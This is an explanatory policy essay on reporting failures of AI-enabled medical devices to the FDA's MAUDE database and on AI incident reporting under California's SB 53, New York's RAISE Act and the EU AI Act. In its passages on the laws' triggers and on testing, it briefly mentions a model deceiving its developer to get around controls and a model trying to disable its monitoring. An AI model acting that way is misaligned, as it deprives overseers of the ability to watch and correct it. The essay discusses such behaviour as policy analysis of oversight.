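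Suppose a device gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five patients with an 80 percent risk should be healthy. Now suppose it gives the same 80 percent to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 are ill. The device is badly calibrated, meaning that the risks it gives do not match how often the disease occurs. If the risks had been right, the expected number of ill patients would have been

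100 × 0.8 = 80

with a standard deviation, the typical variation due to chance, of

√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4

Thirty is more than 12 standard deviations below 80, so chance cannot explain the shortfall. But each of the 70 healthy patients received a result that could have been correct, so their doctors have no malfunction to report.

Smaller errors take more patients to detect. If 75 of the 100 were ill instead of the expected 80, the gap would be only slightly more than one standard deviation and could easily be due to chance. Among 1,000 patients, the same error would produce 750 cases instead of 800, a gap of about four standard deviations. To find it, someone would have to learn the true diagnosis of all 1,000, including those who never came back.

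A device that was well calibrated when the FDA authorised it can also become less accurate. One cause is covariate shift, a change in the mix of patients. A glucose device developed with data from obese younger men may do worse when older, slimmer men start using it, because its training data included fewer people like them. This can happen even if the relationship between patients' characteristics and diabetes is the same in both groups.

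Concept drift is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. In the weeks after US hospitals admitted their first COVID-19 patients, alerts from one widely used sepsis model more than doubled. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model did not reliably distinguish bacterial sepsis from COVID-19. To a nurse, each extra alert would have looked like an ordinary false alarm. The increase became visible only when researchers counted alerts across 24 hospitals.

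A device may also treat similar patients differently. Computer scientists express the opposite property, stability, as a limit on how far apart two results can be:

difference between results ≤ *L* × difference between patients

Here *L* is a fixed number, so nearly identical patients must get nearly identical results. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that has learned to look for strong contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin. It would flag more harmless moles on pale patients than on darker-skinned patients with the same medical risk. Each error would look like an isolated false alarm, and only a comparison between patients would reveal the pattern.

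These problems can occur without a death, a serious injury or an obvious breakdown, so nobody has a clear duty to report them. Doctors may also stop using a tool that doesn't help them without telling the manufacturer. The reporting rule's broad definition of a malfunction arguably covers some of these failures already. For example, a device would seem to have malfunctioned if its label says it detects 90 percent of tumours but it detects 70 percent in practice. But the rule does not require anyone to look for such a shortfall.

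### What a lack of reports means

Most AI-enabled devices have no reports in MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) matched 691 devices to MAUDE by authorisation number and found 489 reports, which covered only 36 of the devices. Babic and colleagues had found almost twice as many reports for an overlapping set of devices, so the totals depend heavily on how researchers match reports to devices.

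The 655 devices without reports may be safe, rarely used, or failing in ways that nobody has noticed. Some may also be too new for problems to have emerged. Only 2.0 percent of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards had reports, compared with 7.1 percent of older ones. MAUDE data can't distinguish between these explanations because they lack a denominator, such as the number of times each device was used.

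Recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product, offer a partial check on MAUDE reports. Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports (38.9 percent) and 26 of the 655 without (4.0 percent). Reports tend to accompany real problems, but 26 of the 40 recalled devices (65 percent) had no report in MAUDE.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched by company and product name instead and got nearly the same result. Of 903 devices, companies had recalled 43, and 29 of those had no report in MAUDE, so anyone who relied on MAUDE for warnings would have missed about two-thirds of the recalled devices. Seven of the 29 did appear in safety notices on European regulators' websites. A recall without a report isn't always a failure of the system, since the company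 may have found the fault in its own tests before it affected anyone.

Devices with weaker evidence before sale might also be recalled more often. Companies recalled 7.8 percent of the devices that had no clinical performance study, compared with 2.6 percent of those that had one. The results became much less certain when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. The estimated recall rate for devices with missing information about such studies was 1.39 times the rate for devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The estimated rate was roughly three times as high for devices with reported problems in how people used them, but that range also just includes no difference.

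The clearest result was that companies recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1 percent of software-only products. Software-only products may be safer, but their failures can also be harder to notice. Staff can see when a scanner stops working, while a program that misses tumours keeps producing normal-looking results.

MAUDE probably has few reports about AI-enabled devices at least partly because it misses failures. ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year, and 9 percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected care, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. The survey is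 small and also covers AI tools that are not medical devices, so it cannot give an error rate for the devices in MAUDE.

Clinical trials could show whether the devices help or harm patients, but there are hardly any. Lunde (2026) searched for studies of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 and found only 3 devices that had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission.

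### Proposed repairs

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed a device's training data or the conditions in which hospitals use it have changed. The updates would also cover performance, including whether similar patients get similar results. This would capture failures that reports about individual patients miss. But manufacturers can only report changes they know about, and Babic and colleagues concede that a patient population can shift without the manufacturer noticing. A company would need hospitals to send it patients' eventual diagnoses. Manufacturers' record with the existing 30-day deadline is also a reason to check that the updates arrive.

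The paper also supports labels modelled on nutrition facts, which would state whose data the developers used to train and test a device. A hospital in California could then see that a tool had been tested only on middle-aged white men in New York. Labels are cheap and would help hospitals decide what to buy, but they don't show changes after purchase, and people don't always follow them. MAUDE contains five reports of people who used a consumer heart monitor during a heart attack and got a normal rhythm result. The label said the device could not detect heart attacks. At least one person delayed seeking help because of the result.

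The FDA has been considering ways to measure device performance more directly. In September 2025 it asked for advice on how to detect changes in the performance of AI-enabled devices after hospitals start using them, as RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reported. The American Hospital Association replied that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", according to 24x7. The concern is fair because hospitals hold the diagnoses that such monitoring needs and would have to do much of the work.

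In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper suggests testing devices periodically against standard sets of questions, having clinicians review samples of their output, and watching for declines in performance. It also raises the question of how a manufacturer could detect changes to an underlying model that belongs to another company. Such changes could alter a device's behaviour without any action by its manufacturer.

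The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before authorising a device in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This makes sense only if the monitoring works from the first day of sale, and MAUDE could not provide that. Lenz, who advises device companies, noted that the FDA has suggested such exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warned that formal policy could be months or years away. By November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). The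 FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, so rules limited to such devices would not apply to the roughly 1,450 existing AI-enabled devices.

In August 2026, ECRI opened its existing network for reporting device problems to errors and near misses involving AI tools, whether or not the tools are medical devices. ECRI investigates the reports and shares its findings with whoever sent them, but someone still has to notice an error before it can be reported. ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices also run a patient safety organization, which has more than 8 million reports of safety events.

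In November ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, disclosed that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI-enabled devices in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part so that it can measure how devices perform over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or names of hospitals. He also questioned how much protection a human reviewer provides. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray that an AI system has read, but it won't know how many of the system's mistakes the doctors catch unless it also checks their work.

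## How AI incident reporting rules compare with the medical systems

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics how the state should govern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which has a chapter on "adverse event reporting", a term they took from the American systems for reporting harm from vaccines, drugs and devices. California and New York have since passed reporting laws, and the European Union has its own rules.

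### What the California report borrowed

AI companies know far more than governments about how people use their models and what goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues argued that incident reports would narrow this gap without requiring regulators to predict every harm. Reporting would also take fairly little work, because companies would have to act only after an incident and regulators could wait for reports instead of monitoring every company.

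An agency that waits for reports is relying on passive surveillance, and hospitals that did the same missed most of the harm to their patients. Waiting for reports keeps costs low, but it also means the agency misses incidents that nobody reports. Bommasani and colleagues accept part of this point, since they present reporting as a complement to trials and large studies, not a replacement.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so. The Institute of Medicine had instead used the severity of the harm to decide which reports should be mandatory. The Californian plan would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields had made useful reports hard to find, and the agency would widen the list as it learned. Reports would go to the regulators that already know the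 field. They could stay confidential to protect company secrets, but agencies might share anonymised findings with other developers.

The chapter acknowledges three difficulties. First, nobody yet knows which AI events will matter, so any definition of a reportable event will be too wide or too narrow. Second, someone has to read and investigate the reports, and a federal system of mandatory cyber-incident reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Third, people often ignore reporting duties, as happened with vaccine reactions. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that reporting may work best for risks that companies want to fix, or when the law gives some protection to people who report.

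They also suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested a model thoroughly before release and published a summary. This fits badly with their other suggestions, because reports are collected after release to catch problems that testing misses. The infusion pump in the earlier example would have passed its tests.

### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

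- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or from their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

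Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Law firms disagree about who must report. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) limited the duty to large developers, while ZwillGen applied it to all frontier developers. The statute's wording supports ZwillGen's reading. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the bill text reproduced by Sidley.

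The public can search MAUDE but cannot obtain SB 53 reports through California's public records law. According to the law's text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information.

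New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A report must include the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Wikipedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* also lists a 24-hour limit for imminent danger and annual public reports from 2028.

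The EU has two sets of rules. Article 73 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company that supplies the system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The company must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, because European device law already requires reports of injuries.

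The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect.

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but Article 55 binds them either way. Signatories commit to sending updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They also commit to looking for incidents in news stories, social media and research, and to making it easy for users to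 report them.

| | 2005 Act | FDA device rule | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 73 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Care providers, by choice | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | Frontier developers; the public may | Frontier developers; the public may | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
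| Trigger | Any event the provider chooses | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Catastrophic harm, certain injuries, or dangerous deception | Close to California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disrupted critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Certainty about cause | None needed | Information reasonably suggests the device may have contributed | Injury must result from the incident | Injury must result from the loss of control | Causal link established or reasonably likely; suspicion is enough for a death | Awareness that the model was involved |
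| Deadline | None | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; 10 working days for hospitals | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a security breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Who can read it | The PSO | The public, with some details removed | State officials, who may share it with other governments | State office | National authorities | EU AI Office and national authorities |
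| Legal protection | Privileged in most court cases | Not an admission of fault | Exempt from public records law | No private right to sue under the Act | Officials must keep it confidential | Officials must keep it confidential |
| Usage figures required | No | No | No | No | No | No, but related near-miss data |

The deadlines look strict compared with the FDA's 30 days, but what triggers a report matters more, and California's triggers are far narrower than the FDA's. The FDA requires a manufacturer to report a pump that ran too fast even if a nurse stopped it before the patient was harmed. Under California's SB 53, a developer whose frontier model's weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The EU code would require a report within five days. Apart from the item on deception, California's triggers leave out near misses, which the Institute of Medicine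 considered the most useful events to learn from.

California's standard of proof is also higher. A device maker must report when it has information suggesting that its product may have contributed to an injury. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for suspected cases. If someone with no training in biology made a toxin after months of using several chatbots, each developer could reasonably doubt that its own model's help was decisive, and might wait indefinitely for proof before reporting.

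None of the four AI rules requires companies to report how much their models are used. A regulator that receives three reports from one company and one from another won't know whether the first company's models are more dangerous, more widely used or better monitored. MAUDE reports can't be used to compare devices for the same reason.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. A draft from Senate negotiators would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). New York has partly prepared for federal rules. Davis Polk noted that the state's new office can accept them as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

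### Clinical AI outside the device rules

An AI assistant might recommend an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of a patient's blood thinner, warfarin, and causes bleeding. If the assistant is a medical device, its manufacturer may have to report the injury to the FDA. If it isn't, nobody has to file a device report, however severe the injury. SB 53 would not cover the case either, because harm to one patient is not a catastrophe under the law and nobody lost control of the model.

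Many clinical tools are not regulated as devices. In 2016, Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device, including administrative programs and certain tools whose reasoning a doctor can check independently. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked the FDA not to treat software outside that definition as a device. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator released a draft bill in October 2026 that would give the FDA new authority over AI.

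Confidential reporting doesn't depend on the legal definition of a device, so a hospital can already send the warfarin case to its PSO. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed HHS to work with PSOs on a common way of identifying clinical errors caused by AI and on specifications for a central repository of harmful incidents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 2005 Act's protections stayed in place.

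A patient safety organization (PSO) form may still lack what an investigator needs, because the same AI assistant can give a different answer after an update or when a doctor phrases the question differently. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed that hospitals hold review meetings on AI errors and near misses, modelled on the morbidity and mortality conferences where surgeons review, without assigning blame, cases that went badly.

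The clinician who notices the problem would record the tool, what it was asked, what it answered and what a safe answer would have been. Investigators would then add the model version and system logs if they could get them. A panel of clinicians, pharmacists and technical staff would classify each case in four steps, which for the warfarin case, one of the paper's own examples, look like this:

1. Trigger: an older patient on warfarin needs an antibiotic for a urinary infection.
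2. Mechanism: the AI fails to account for the interaction between the drugs.
3. Clinical pathway: it recommends an antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding.
4. Corrective action: the hospital adds an automatic interaction check and a pharmacist's review.

Someone would be responsible for carrying out the correction by a set date. This is an advantage over a database, where a report can sit unread. If logs were missing, the review would still go ahead, and the panel would record their absence as a weakness to fix.

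The evidence so far is thin. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications across five cases, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. The cases were written to demonstrate the method, and real ones will be messier. Hospitals would also have to decide how to protect the records. A review inside the patient safety evaluation system could be privileged, but many corrections depend on the software's vendor, who needs to know what went wrong.

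Mui and colleagues stress that their meetings are "not another reporting channel", so a hospital still has to discover the error some other way. They also exclude patients who use consumer chatbots on their own. If someone takes a dangerous dose at home on a chatbot's advice, the hospital staff who treat the overdose may never ask where the advice came from. No system described here would reliably capture that case in the United States.

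### Where the medical comparison holds

AI developers, like device makers, judge whether their own failures must be reported, so the people deciding work for the company that the report would harm. A frontier developer, for example, has to decide whether its model's deception shows a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe, and its own safety staff could easily disagree about that.

Fear of liability affects AI incident reporting too. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but this protection is much weaker than the privilege hospitals get. A plaintiff who sues a developer can still ask the court for the company's internal account of what happened. Lawyers will probably advise developers to write as little as possible, which they can do because SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement" of the incident.

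Developers may also be the last to hear of harm, because a company that sells access to a model often has no contact with the people affected by the products others build on it. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups have argued that makers should be responsible for these devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups are right about testing, but a hospital can see things a developer can't, such as whether a patient was readmitted a week later.

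### Where AI is different

A pump manufacturer doesn't have a recording of every infusion. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep a log of every conversation, which gives it both a denominator and a way to search for failures that nobody reported. Suppose it checks a random sample of 10,000 conversations about medicines and finds dangerous advice in five. If users have 2 million such conversations a month, the estimate is

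2,000,000 × 5 / 10,000 = 1,000 dangerous answers a month

With only five cases, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 300 and 2,300. Even so, no one could make such an estimate from MAUDE. The logs contain the advice but not whether anyone followed it, and searching them raises privacy concerns. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no logs of what happens on other people's computers. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that the companies hosting such models could publish counts of downloads or queries.

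Companies have mostly kept this information private. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on transparency. The lowest average score, 15 percent, was for information about the effects of their models after release. A regulator would have to ask companies for denominators, but could get them far more easily for AI than the FDA can for devices.

Confidentiality is harder to preserve for frontier developers than for hospitals because there are so few developers. A PSO can hide one hospital among dozens, but anyone who follows the news may be able to tell which companies were involved from an anonymised summary of two incidents. But with so few companies to watch, a state office could investigate every report in depth, as federal investigators do with air crashes. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, too many to investigate this way.

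Medicine also has no good parallel for some of the most worrying AI behaviour. A developer may find during testing that a model tries to disable its monitoring, when no one has been injured and the model may not be on sale. SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. This is sensible, because otherwise companies that tested more thoroughly would have more incidents to report, but such a result may be the best warning available. California partly fills the gap by requiring large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. These are due every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. They are more like the regular performance updates proposed for AI-enabled devices than like incident reports.

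### The dispute over mandatory reporting

Bommasani and colleagues make the best case for mandatory reporting. Developers hold information that nobody else has, and they have little reason to volunteer it when it would reveal serious problems. Requiring developers to report, while also letting users report directly, gives the regulator two independent sources of information about the same model. If users describe a failure the developer never mentioned, the regulator knows what to investigate. The history of medical devices supports this argument, because when hospitals had no duty to report, the FDA heard about almost none of the device problems they knew of.

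The Institute of Medicine's committee made the best argument for voluntary reporting, which it defended for near misses. It argued that people who fear punishment or lawsuits report only what they can't hide. Bommasani and colleagues' own evidence of poor compliance with mandatory vaccine reporting supports this argument. An AI company facing a fine might choose not to search its logs, since SB 53's deadline starts only when it discovers an incident.

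These arguments concern different events, so a government could accept both. It could require reports of serious harm and stolen weights, which a company would struggle to deny later, and protect voluntary reports of near misses and test results. Neither policy would help with incidents that developers have not noticed. Of the rules compared here, only the EU code commits companies to look for such incidents, and it binds only companies that sign it.
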